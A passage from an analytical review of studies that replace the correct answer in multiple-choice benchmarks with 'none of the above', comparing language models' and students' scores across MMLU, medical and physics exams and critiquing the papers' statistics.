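Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, replaced only the right answer with "none of the above" (NOTA). They first gave seven models knowledge questions from MMLU and from a medical set, MedMCQA, with the options in every possible order. For each model they kept only the questions it got right in every order, so lucky guesses can have had almost no effect. After the swap, GPT-4o chose NOTA on 60% of its MMLU questions and GPT-4o mini on 44%. The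 other five chose it on 17% to 25%.

The researchers then added solved examples in which NOTA was the answer, which would probably show a student that NOTA could be right. GPT-4o's score rose to 69%, but Llama 2 13B's fell from 17% to 7%, and from 12% to zero on the medical questions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model picks the option that seems least wrong, without treating it as the only right one. Their main evidence comes from asking about each option separately, which reveals errors that an ordinary multiple-choice score doesn't show. On questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options, GPT-4o correctly rejected only 73% of the wrong options, and Llama 3 70B only 42%.

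### Removing the right answer across MMLU

Tam and colleagues ran the swap on 28 models, from very small ones to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each model reasoned step by step before answering. The mean score was 0.738 on ordinary MMLU questions, 0.674 when "none of the above" was a wrong option and 0.350 when it was the right answer.

The language models scored higher than the students in the study by DiBattista and colleagues on ordinary questions, but lower when NOTA was the key. The students' scores fell from 0.61 to 0.42. The patchy-knowledge model makes the comparison fairer by accounting for the different starting scores. It predicts that someone who scores 0.74 on ordinary questions will score 0.68 with NOTA as a distractor and 0.47 with NOTA as the key. The language models scored very close to the first prediction and 12 points below the second.

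Models differed widely around that average. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.908 to 0.657, almost exactly as the patchy-knowledge model predicts. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.802 to 0.206, far below the predicted 0.53. Tam and colleagues describe a consistent drop of 30–50% regardless of scale, but the drops in their table range from 16 to 60 percentage points, and eight of the 28 models fall outside the 30–50 range. Four of those eight are the weakest models in the test, whose low starting scores limited how far they could fall.

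With NOTA as a distractor, all 28 models scored a little lower than on the ordinary questions. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98. Most experimenters found no significant loss for students in this condition, but Tam and colleagues had thousands of questions per model, so they could detect a loss that a classroom experiment would miss.

They also measured the confidence of one model, GPT-4o mini, by the probability it gave to its chosen letter. That probability fell by only 0.03 on average when NOTA was the right answer. Students in the bank-robbery experiment became much less confident when the right answer was missing. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but a drop of 0.03 would give a user little warning that something was wrong with the answer options.

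Losses were smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics and human aging, but the published figures for their size differ. In the abstract, Tam and colleagues give a drop of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. In the body, the drop is 18% for college mathematics, 20% for high-school mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. The abstract's figures may be percentage points and the body's the share of marks lost, though the paper doesn't say so. From an ordinary score of 73%, a fall of 48.1 points would be a loss of 66%, and a fall of 14.6 points would be a loss of 20%. The conclusion also gives a fall from 63.2% to 28.5%, but this is for one small Llama model in a training experiment, not for the 28 models.

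### A public test and a private one

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" to find out how much models rely on memory. They compared MMLU with 1,003 university-entrance questions that had never been public. MMLU has been on the internet for years, so models may have seen its questions during training (contamination). Both tests were in English and Spanish, and the models were told to reply with only the letter of their answer.

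The scores below are for the English versions:

| Model | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, NOTA as key | Private exam, ordinary | Private exam, NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

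On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The average MMLU score fell 36 points, from 0.66 to 0.30, close to the 39-point drop that Tam and colleagues found.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that NOTA has no association with the question, so a model can't retrieve it from memory and has to reject the other options one by one. They add that NOTA is rarely the right answer in the exams in models' training data, so a model relying on association alone would avoid it and score below chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did both. If they are right, the models with the largest losses rely most on memory. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini had the smallest relative losses on English MMLU. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

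The prompt asked for only a letter, so GPT-4o and Claude had to answer at once. Reasoning models work through a question before answering, even with such a prompt, so part of their advantage may come from having had the chance to check each option.

Even a reasoning model's losses depend heavily on the subject. When reporting results for single subjects, Sánchez Salido and colleagues rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. On the private exam, o3-mini scored 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the swap, but its literature score fell from 0.65 to 0.05. A general bias against choosing NOTA should have lowered the mathematics score too.

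The evidence for contamination is weaker than the paper suggests. Losses were seven percentage points larger on the public test, but the two tests also differ in subjects and difficulty, and some of the private questions have only three options, which leaves fewer options to reject. The abstract also states that models lost more in each test's original language, where they are more likely to have seen the questions. In the paper's own averages, however, they lost slightly more in the other language. On MMLU, which was written in English, models lost 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, which was written in Spanish, they lost 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to be evidence for or against contamination.

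(The paper also counts 15 models in its text and lists 16 in its table. Its averages are correct for 16.)

### All of the above as a fifth option

Tam and colleagues also added "all of the above" (AOTA) to the MMLU questions as a fifth option, which was always wrong. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, and their scores with and without AOTA had a correlation of 0.990. The researchers conclude that AOTA hardly distracts models.

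Tam and colleagues contrast this with a lower correlation of 0.869 for NOTA. That comparison is probably unfair, because 0.869 appears to be the correlation for NOTA as the key. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.86 between ordinary questions and questions with NOTA as the key, and Tam and colleagues report 0.98 for NOTA as a distractor. So when AOTA and NOTA are wrong options, they change the ranking about equally little.

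A high correlation doesn't rule out that AOTA lowered scores, since it would be just as high if every model lost five points. Students found AOTA hard only when it was the correct answer, and Tam and colleagues never made it the correct answer. So their experiment doesn't show whether a language model stops at the first true option, as students seem to.

### Replacing an option at random

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) used a program to make six old benchmarks harder. The program replaces one randomly chosen option in each question with NOTA. If that option was the right answer, NOTA becomes the key. They tested 18 models with downloadable weights on the altered benchmarks, and put five solved examples in each prompt so that most prompts would include a case where NOTA was right.

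Scores fell by 12.1 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.9%. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 7.3 points, though it started lower, at 60.8%. Elhady and colleagues take this as a sign that better reasoning helps.

A loss of 12 points looks small beside the 39 that Tam and colleagues found, but most of the questions here still contain the right answer. With four options, the program removes it from one question in four. Applying the means from Tam and colleagues to such a mixture gives

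$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.350) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.674) = 0.593$$

which is 14.5 points below the ordinary 0.738. The program also leaves about a fifth of MMLU unchanged because NOTA wouldn't suit those questions, and that lowers the expected loss to 11.6 points. The two studies seem to agree almost perfectly.

That agreement is partly luck, because the average loss was smaller than predicted across three of the six benchmarks and larger across the other three. Elhady and colleagues report separate results for 14 of the models on three benchmarks from the MMLU family, where the average loss was only 5.6 points. One of these, MMLU-Pro, usually has ten options, so NOTA is the right answer to only about one question in ten, but that explains only a small part of the gap. If the average loss was 5.6 points on the three MMLU benchmarks and about 12 on all six, it must have been around 19 on the other three.

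Letting the models reason step by step made little difference on the three MMLU sets. The average loss was 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without. Again, the losses varied widely between models. With step-by-step reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, while the version trained to follow instructions lost 1.7.

Random replacement is suitable for making a benchmark harder, but it is a poor way to measure whether models can reject a list of wrong answers. At least three quarters of the questions don't require them to, so a model that never chooses NOTA can still score well.

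### Medical and physics exams

A model that sticks to a wrong answer could do real harm in medicine, and the most widely reported of these experiments comes from there. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now correct. Sixty-eight questions passed, and six models answered them in both forms with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 68:

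| Model | Ordinary | NOTA as key | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The losses range from 9 to 38 percentage points. The two reasoning models lost the least, as in the Spanish study. Here every model could reason before it answered, so the prompt can't explain the reasoning models' smaller losses.

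Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions of the questions, because the medicine hasn't changed, and that a lower score after the swap suggests pattern-matching. But no doctors or students took the 68 questions. Students lose marks after the same swap on other tests, and few people would conclude that they can't reason. A fair test of the argument would need doctors' scores on the same questions.

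The article gives conflicting figures for three of the models. In its table, Claude lost 18 questions, Gemini 23 and GPT-4o 25. In its text, Claude lost 23, Gemini 25 and GPT-4o 18. The table is probably correct, because each row adds up and the models are in order of increasing loss, as described in its footnote. But the table may have the names on the wrong rows, in which case GPT-4o would be the best of the four ordinary models rather than the second worst.

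The confidence intervals have a different fault. Resampling 68 questions should give limits that are multiples of 1/68, or 1.47%, but all the published limits are multiples of 1/74. The interval for DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs from 2.70% to 18.92%, which is 2/74 to 14/74. The intervals may be left over from an earlier set of 74 questions. The paper also gives two different methods for calculating them, resampling in the methods section and a McNemar test in the footnote to the table.

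For five of the models, the losses are too large for this to matter, but the result for DeepSeek-R1 is less clear. The article reports only a net loss of six questions for that model, while an exact McNemar test uses the separate counts of losses and gains, meaning the questions that a model got right in one form and wrong in the other. Six losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.03, but seven losses and one gain would give 0.07. It is therefore less certain than the article suggests that DeepSeek-R1, the best model, lost any accuracy.

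A group of medical physicists at the Mayo Clinic had already tried the swap on GPT-4 in *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics*. They repeated it with five newer models in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2025), using the same 100 questions on the physics of radiation treatment. All five models scored above 80% on the ordinary questions, and OpenAI's o1-preview beat the majority vote of nine medical physicists. Every model did much worse when NOTA was the right answer. o1-preview and GPT-4o did best in that version, especially on the 17 questions that need a calculation.

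On those 17 questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 24% right when the prompt asked it to solve the problem, and 68% when the prompt told it to explain its reasoning first and then work step by step. The questions and options were the same, so the model must often have been able to work out that no option was right, but failed to do so under the shorter prompt. The longer prompt changed the overall scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one percentage point.

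The physicists didn't give the altered exam to people, since a person would soon notice that the answer was always NOTA. A model given each question in a fresh conversation can't detect this pattern, so researchers can make NOTA the correct answer to every question without the problem that affected Klapproth's experiment.

### Which questions can take the swap

All of these scores assume that NOTA really is correct once the key has gone, which is doubtful for single-best questions. The researchers dealt with this in very different ways:

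| Study | How the researchers checked the questions | Questions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | No check, though they thought most of MMLU suitable | All |
| Radiation oncology physics | No check | All 100 |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | A text search for options such as "all of the above" | 95% of MMLU |
| Elhady and colleagues | A small language model trained to spot single-best questions | About 80% of MMLU |
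| Tam and colleagues | GPT-4o with written criteria | 50% to 73% of MMLU, depending on the field |
| Bedi and colleagues | A clinician | 68 of 100 |

The text search used by Sánchez Salido and colleagues removes only questions whose options would clash with NOTA. It cannot detect that "embryo" becomes a tempting answer once "fetus" has been removed. Elhady and colleagues looked for questions with this problem, called single-best questions. They labelled 1,000 questions by hand, had GPT-4o mini label 3,000 more, and trained a small model on those labels. The model identified 98.9% of the single-best questions, so it can have missed few that met their definition.

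Tam and colleagues reject about twice as many questions, because they also require one exact answer and rule out sequences. They leave out the whole MMLU subject on moral scenarios. One of its questions asks whether it is wrong to brake hard to avoid a ball in the road, and whether it is wrong to teach one's children the xylophone. The options are the four possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so if NOTA replaces the right one, choosing NOTA is just an indirect way of choosing the missing combination.

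How well GPT-4o applied the criteria is unclear. On a sample of 200 questions, Tam and colleagues report that it agreed with human labels 72.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The kappa of 0.82 and the observed agreement of 72.4% can't both be right, because chance agreement can't be negative and so kappa can't be higher than observed agreement. If people and GPT-4o each accepted about 60% of the questions, they would agree 52% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 72.4% would then give a kappa of about 0.43, which is moderate agreement at best. Swapping the two figures wouldn't fix the inconsistency, since 82% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.63.

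Suppose 72.4% is correct and half of the disagreements were questions GPT-4o accepted but people would have rejected. Those unsuitable questions would make up about 23% of the test. If the models had missed NOTA on all of them, those questions would account for about 17 of the 39 points lost, which is less than half.

A comparison of the two MMLU studies suggests that the true share is smaller. Both studies tested three of the same models. Gemma 2 27B lost 39 points on Tam and colleagues' filtered questions and 43 on Sánchez Salido and colleagues' almost unfiltered ones. Mixtral 8x7B lost 41 and 39 respectively, and Llama 3 8B lost 38 on both. If single-best questions caused much of the loss, the stricter filter should have reduced it noticeably. Either the filter missed too many of these questions, or they matter less than expected. The prompts also differed, which could have hidden an effect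 of the filter.

Medical questions are probably harder to repair than MMLU questions, because so many of them ask for the best course of action. Bedi and colleagues had to discard 32 of their 100 questions. If they had kept those 32 and every model had failed to choose NOTA on all of them, the average drop in accuracy would have risen from 27 points to about 47.

Even the 68 questions that passed may have this problem. According to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, each asks for the most appropriate next step in treatment or diagnosis. In one, a newborn's foot turns inwards, a condition that usually corrects itself, and the right answer was "Reassurance". With that option gone, a clinician can say that none of the other steps is appropriate. A model that takes "most appropriate" literally may still choose the best remaining option,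 as a student might, and that answer is scored the same as one that comes from not knowing the condition.

### Newer models

All the models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, and today's strongest models are far more capable. Two studies from 2026 include later models, but neither repeats the earlier experiments exactly.

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.1-mini, on finance exam questions. They removed information needed to answer each question, then replaced the recorded answer with NOTA. They report that open-source models in particular did worse when no option was right. But the missing information makes these scores hard to interpret. In one example, the original question states that a bond's yield will fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The altered question leaves the number out and asks for the most likely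 fall, with 10, 20 and 30 basis points and NOTA as the options. GPT-5.1-mini replied that it couldn't answer the question and that 20 seemed right. Nothing in the altered question favors 25 over 20, so NOTA isn't clearly correct, and it was quite reasonable for the model to say it couldn't answer.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, provide better evidence. They took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, after filtering out those where another option might still count as right, and removed the correct answer from each. In place of a printed NOTA option, the model could reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt told it to do so if no listed option was valid, and set a penalty of one point for choosing a wrong option. The models reasoned step by step:

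| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Abstained when the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% |

The newer models did better than the GPT-4.1 models, but none abstained as often as it had answered correctly. The test was easier than a NOTA question because the prompt included a warning that there might be no valid answer, but harder because an MMLU-Pro question can leave nine wrong options to reject, compared with three in MMLU. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the losses of 15 to 20 points or percent that Tam and colleagues found in mathematics.

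Mathematics is also the subject in which older models lost least. Kim and Jung ran a smaller test of two models on 340 four-option questions from many MMLU subjects. GPT-5-mini answered 94.0% of the ordinary questions correctly but abstained on only 53.5% when the right answer was missing. It lost about 40 points, against 12 in mathematics, even though it had only three wrong options to reject. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 75.9% to 59.7%. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets of questions differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. Still, the difference matches the pattern in older models, and GPT-5-mini's 40-point loss is as large as the average that Tam and colleagues found for models a generation earlier.

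## Experiments that separate not knowing from not rejecting

When NOTA is the key, a low score shows that a model chose wrong options, but not why. The model may never have known the answer, and may have got the ordinary question right by luck or association. It may have known the answer but not checked the options against it. Or it may have noticed that nothing fitted and chosen an option anyway, because it avoids NOTA or assumes that every question has an answer on the list. Each explanation needs a different test:

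| Why the model missed NOTA | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| It never knew the answer | Use only questions it has already solved, or ask it without any options |
| It knew the answer but didn't check the options | Read its working, or make it reason before it answers |
| It avoids the NOTA option | Reword NOTA, or drop it and let the model reply that nothing fits |
| It assumes that one option must be right | Warn it that this may be false, or train it on questions where it is false |

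Bedi and colleagues took the drop in scores on their medical questions as a sign of pattern-matching. That explanation fits if the model lacked the knowledge to answer or didn't check the options, but not if it worked out the right answer, found it missing and picked something else because it treated doing so as required.

### What the average scores imply

The averages that Tam and colleagues published for their 28 language models are enough to apply the know-or-guess model. With *k* for the share of answers known, *v* for the chance of choosing NOTA on those questions and *g* for a guesser's chance of choosing it, the scores of 0.738 on ordinary questions and 0.350 with NOTA as the key give

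$$k = \frac{0.738 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.65 \qquad 0.65v + 0.35g = 0.350$$

If the language models never choose NOTA when they guess, *v* is 0.54, which means they missed NOTA on 46% of the questions they "knew". If they choose it in a quarter of their guesses, *v* falls to 0.40 and the share they missed rises to 60%. The same calculation for the students in DiBattista and colleagues' study, assuming four options, gives *v* values of 0.86 and 0.60.

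The uncertainty about guessing matters little for a strong model, because it has few answers left to guess. DeepSeek-V3 has a *k* of 0.88 and a *v* between 0.71 and 0.75. Claude 3 Haiku has a *k* of 0.74 but a *v* between 0.19 and 0.28.

Avoidance of NOTA can't explain all of this. When NOTA replaced a distractor, a model that never chose it would be right a third of the time when guessing, which would raise the average from 0.738 to about 0.77, but the actual average was 0.674. Either the models switched from some right answers to NOTA, or they chose NOTA more often than chance when guessing, and a model that avoids NOTA would do neither.

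The limit on reply length may also have lowered scores in both NOTA formats. Tam and colleagues capped each reply at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), so a model still working through four doubtful options at that point would be cut off before giving its answer.

The average also obscures the fact that some models do seem to avoid NOTA. Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.572 on ordinary questions and 0.568 with NOTA as a distractor, but only 0.121 with NOTA as the key. The model seldom chose NOTA when it was the correct answer, and since adding NOTA as a distractor barely changed its score, it can't have lost much by choosing NOTA wrongly.

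As with the students, *v* may also be low because a model could recognise some answers on a list but not produce them, which is a different problem from failing to act on knowledge it had.

### Questions the model had already solved

Kim and Jung chose the questions separately for each model to reduce the effect of missing knowledge. They ran each model three times on the ordinary mathematics questions, then removed the right answers and counted invalid choices only on the questions that model had solved all three times. Wang and colleagues had used a similar filter on older models.

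| Model | Solved in all three runs, out of 1,118 | Invalid choices on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 847 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1,025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1,080 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,068 | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,046 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,004 | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,051 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,032 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 726 | 45.5% |

(Qwen3-8B's figure flatters it. Nearly a quarter of its replies gave no usable choice after the right answer had gone, and the percentages leave those replies out.)

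Not knowing the answer therefore explains few of the stronger models' errors. About 85% of GPT-5's invalid choices were on questions it had solved every time, as were 88% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Faulty questions don't explain the rest either, at least in mathematics. The researchers had dropped 119 of the original 1,237 questions because the recorded answer was doubtful or another option might also be right. One of these asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Its recorded answer is "1:04", but "15:60" is also an option. Dropping such questions lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of invalid choices only from 15.7% to 12.8%.

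A model that answers a question correctly three times is unlikely to have done so by luck. Luck is harder to rule out for the GPT-4.1 models, because they ran at a setting that makes replies nearly identical across runs, so a lucky guess would tend to recur. Three correct answers also don't rule out association, since a model that picks the most familiar option will pick it in every run.

Outside mathematics, a model usually can't compute the answer, so association is a more likely explanation. On mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini made invalid choices on 42.2% of the 309 questions it had solved every time. But some of those choices may have been reasonable, because the set probably still contains some single-best questions. Kim and Jung kept 85% of their mixed-subject questions, more than would meet Tam's stricter criteria.

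Two replies from GPT-5-mini show how a model can go wrong after finding the answer. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series. With all ten options present, the model computed 1.58198 and chose 1.581. Without that option, it computed the same sum and chose 1.618 as the closest value on the list. This mistake is partly understandable, because the ordinary question had already required the model to accept a slightly inexact option (the sum rounds to 1.582).

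The other question asks how many vertices a graph needs before it must contain either three vertices that are all connected to each other or two that are not connected. The answer is 3. When 3 was missing from the options, the model stated that the answer was 3 and that it wasn't listed. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, assumed that the question contained a mistake and that 6 was the intended answer, and chose 6. Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but neither error is pattern-matching in the usual sense.

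### What a warning changes

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the questions each model had already solved. In one version of the prompt, Kim and Jung gave only the scoring rule and told the model to maximise its expected score. In another, they told it to abstain if unsure. In the main version, they told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. These were the rates of invalid choices:

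| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed about 70% of Gemini's errors. The sentence contains no mathematics, so on the questions it fixed, the model must already have been able to reject all the options and lacked only a reason to do so. Telling the model to abstain if unsure didn't help, perhaps because it may calculate with high confidence that the answer is 3 and, when 3 isn't listed, still treat choosing an option as required.

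Changing the penalty for a wrong choice had almost no effect. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13.1% with a penalty of half a point, 12.8% with one point and 13.2% with two. Models may not respond to stakes, but these penalties were too small to show that. A correct answer was supposedly worth four points, so with a one-point penalty, choosing an option raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The threshold is 11% with the smallest penalty and 33% with the largest. If a model treated the question as a misprint and 6 as probably the intended answer, choosing 6 would raise its expected score under all three rules. A penalty of 20 or 50 points would be a better test.

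Written reasoning matters most for models that don't reason unless told to. Without it, invalid choices on solved questions rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These two models also solved only about half of the ordinary questions without written reasoning, so many of their correct answers must have rested on weaker knowledge. GPT-5-mini reasons before it replies even when not told to, and its rate hardly changed (12.8% and 13.4%). For models like Flash-Lite, some of the failures therefore come from not working through the options, as the pattern-matching claim predicts.

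### Questions a model can answer without options

A model that can answer a question without seeing the options doesn't have to rely only on which option seems familiar. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) compared how models did on three forms of the same medical exam questions: the ordinary multiple-choice form, the same form with "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer, and a form without options. For the last form, GPT-4.1 rewrote the final sentence of each question so that it made sense without options, and other language models marked the answers.

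| Model | No options | Ordinary | NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 90.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 87.1% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73.1% | 64.2% | 36.0% |
| MediPhi (medical version of Phi) | 72.1% | 62.6% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.5% | 55.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical version of Gemma) | 69.9% | 64.6% | 5.9% |

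When NOTA was the correct answer, GPT-5-mini would have scored at least 85.8% if it had chosen NOTA on every question it could answer unaided. It scored 64.1%, so it missed NOTA on at least a quarter of those questions. Blendermann and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they tested people on trivia.

On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 90.1% without options and 72.4% with NOTA as the key, and unsuitable questions could account for much of that gap. Cocchieri and colleagues removed only questions that made no sense without their options, 14 of the 1,273 in MedQA. The clinician who checked Bedi's sample of 100 MedQA questions rejected 32. If a third of the questions had a defensible next-best option and GPT-5-mini chose it on just over half of those, that would explain the whole gap. MedGemma's gap on the same questions was 68 points, which is too large to explain this way.

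The marking may also have been lenient. A judge model matched each free answer to one of the original four options, so a vague answer could earn credit for being closer to the correct option than to the others. All six of the smaller models scored higher without options than on the ordinary form, even though a model that can produce an answer should usually be able to pick it from a list. Cocchieri and colleagues think the distractors misled these models. Lenient marking would produce the same pattern, although in a check of 300 matched answers, human reviewers agreed with the judge 95.5% of the time.

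Comparing the models before and after extra medical training depends less on the marking. Gemma's score without options stayed about the same (67.5% before, 69.9% after), but its score when NOTA was the correct answer fell from 15.0% to 5.9%. Phi's NOTA score fell from 36.0% to 25.1%, and its score without options also changed little. In a third pair, based on Llama 3 8B, the NOTA score barely changed. A loss of medical knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower NOTA scores. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches a model to expect a correct option, which would make sense if its training questions always had one.

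The researchers also hid the questions and showed three large models only the options. When NOTA had replaced the key, GPT-5-mini chose it 5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2% and GPT-OSS-120B 16%. Without the question, the models had to guess, and all three chose NOTA less often than the 25% expected by chance. If Tam's models guessed in the same way, their *g* was low and their *v* was closer to 0.54 than to 0.40. But models may guess differently when they can see the question. A model that has to infer the question from the options will probably favor a medical term that could be the answer, because NOTA gives no clue about what the question was.

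Another of their formats lists the right answer as usual and asks the model to pick out the three wrong options. GPT-5-mini did this correctly on 90.1% of questions, about as often as it picked the right answer. A high score doesn't show that the model examined any of the three wrong options, because it can find the right answer and then list everything else. It can't use this shortcut when the right answer isn't among the options.

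### When the prompt offers no way to object

If models simply disliked the NOTA option, leaving it out should help. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with two options, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. They counted a success if the model objected that neither was right or gave the correct answer anyway. In one version, the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed. In another, it gave no warning, and in a third it told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong. These are the results for simple additions, with the share of correct answers when one of the two options was right:

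| Model | One option right | Both wrong, warning | Both wrong, no warning | Both wrong, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 100% | 43% | 92% |

GPT-4o's perfect score when one option was right confirms that it can add. Claude's results are the clearest, because it objected almost every time after the warning and almost never without it, although the sums were the same. Its zero under the instruction to "reply only with A or B" measures obedience, since any objection would have broken that rule.

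Góral and colleagues then replaced the wrong sums with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused to choose. "Chair" is not a familiar or plausible answer to an addition problem, so a model that picks it is following the instructions in the prompt, and its wrong choice is not evidence of pattern-matching.

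Small changes in the prompt also affected how often models objected. Llama 3.1 405B objected 80% of the time on average across six ways of asking for a bare letter, compared with 43% for the original wording. The four models in this test objected more often when the researchers dropped the demand for a letter or let them reason step by step.

Góral and colleagues argue that alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe, can reduce how often it objects. Qwen2-Math-7B's success rate on addition problems given without a warning fell from 99% before alignment to 16% after. DeepSeekMath-7B's fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, but a version trained further on preferences reached 100%, so the effect depends on the training. The high scores before alignment may also be less impressive than they seem, because a model that follows instructions poorly may ignore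 the options and write down the sum, which the scoring rule counts as a success.

Fifty people took a similar test with 27 ordinary questions and three that had no right option. On average, they answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and spotted 2.02 of the three trick questions. The paper also reports that 14 people spotted none and that over 80% struggled, but these figures conflict. If 14 people spotted none, the other 36 must have spotted nearly all of them to reach that average, so at most 21 of the 50 people (42%) can have missed any. Whichever figure is right, some people who could answer the ordinary questions chose an option they should have rejected.

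### Printing the none option

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions about long passages and removed the right answer from two of every five questions. In one format, they merged the options of all five questions into a single list, and the model matched each question to an option or wrote "none". They also gave the same questions one at a time, either with an option stating that none of the answers was correct or with only an instruction to write "none" if none was correct. The models answered without written reasoning.

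The table shows how often five of the models chose a wrong option when the right answer was missing, and how often they wrongly answered "none" when it was there:

| Model | Missing: merged list | Missing: instruction only | Missing: printed option | Present: merged list | Present: printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
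| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 58% | 55% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |

Compared with the merged list, the printed option reduced false answers for all eleven models and increased false abstentions for all except Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the merged list is a different task, with up to 20 options and five questions to answer at once. It is fairer to compare the two formats that ask one question at a time, and there too, printing the option reduced false answers for every model. If these models avoided a printed NOTA option more than other ways of saying "none", printing it should have increased false answers.

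Qwen3-8B almost never wrote "none" when it wasn't a listed option. When it was listed, the model chose it 54% of the time if the correct answer was missing and 19% of the time if the correct answer was present. The model could therefore tell the two cases apart to some extent, which an experiment that relied on the instruction alone would have missed. Part of the improvement comes simply from listing the option, though, because a model that picks letters at random never writes "none" but picks a listed fourth option a quarter of the time.

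The increase in false abstentions suggests that the printed option also made models reject a list on weaker evidence. In the threshold model from the section on laboratory studies, such a change alone raises scores when NOTA is the key and lowers them when it isn't. The researchers didn't report false abstentions for the instruction-only format on these passages, so we can't tell from the fairer comparison how much of the gain came from this change.

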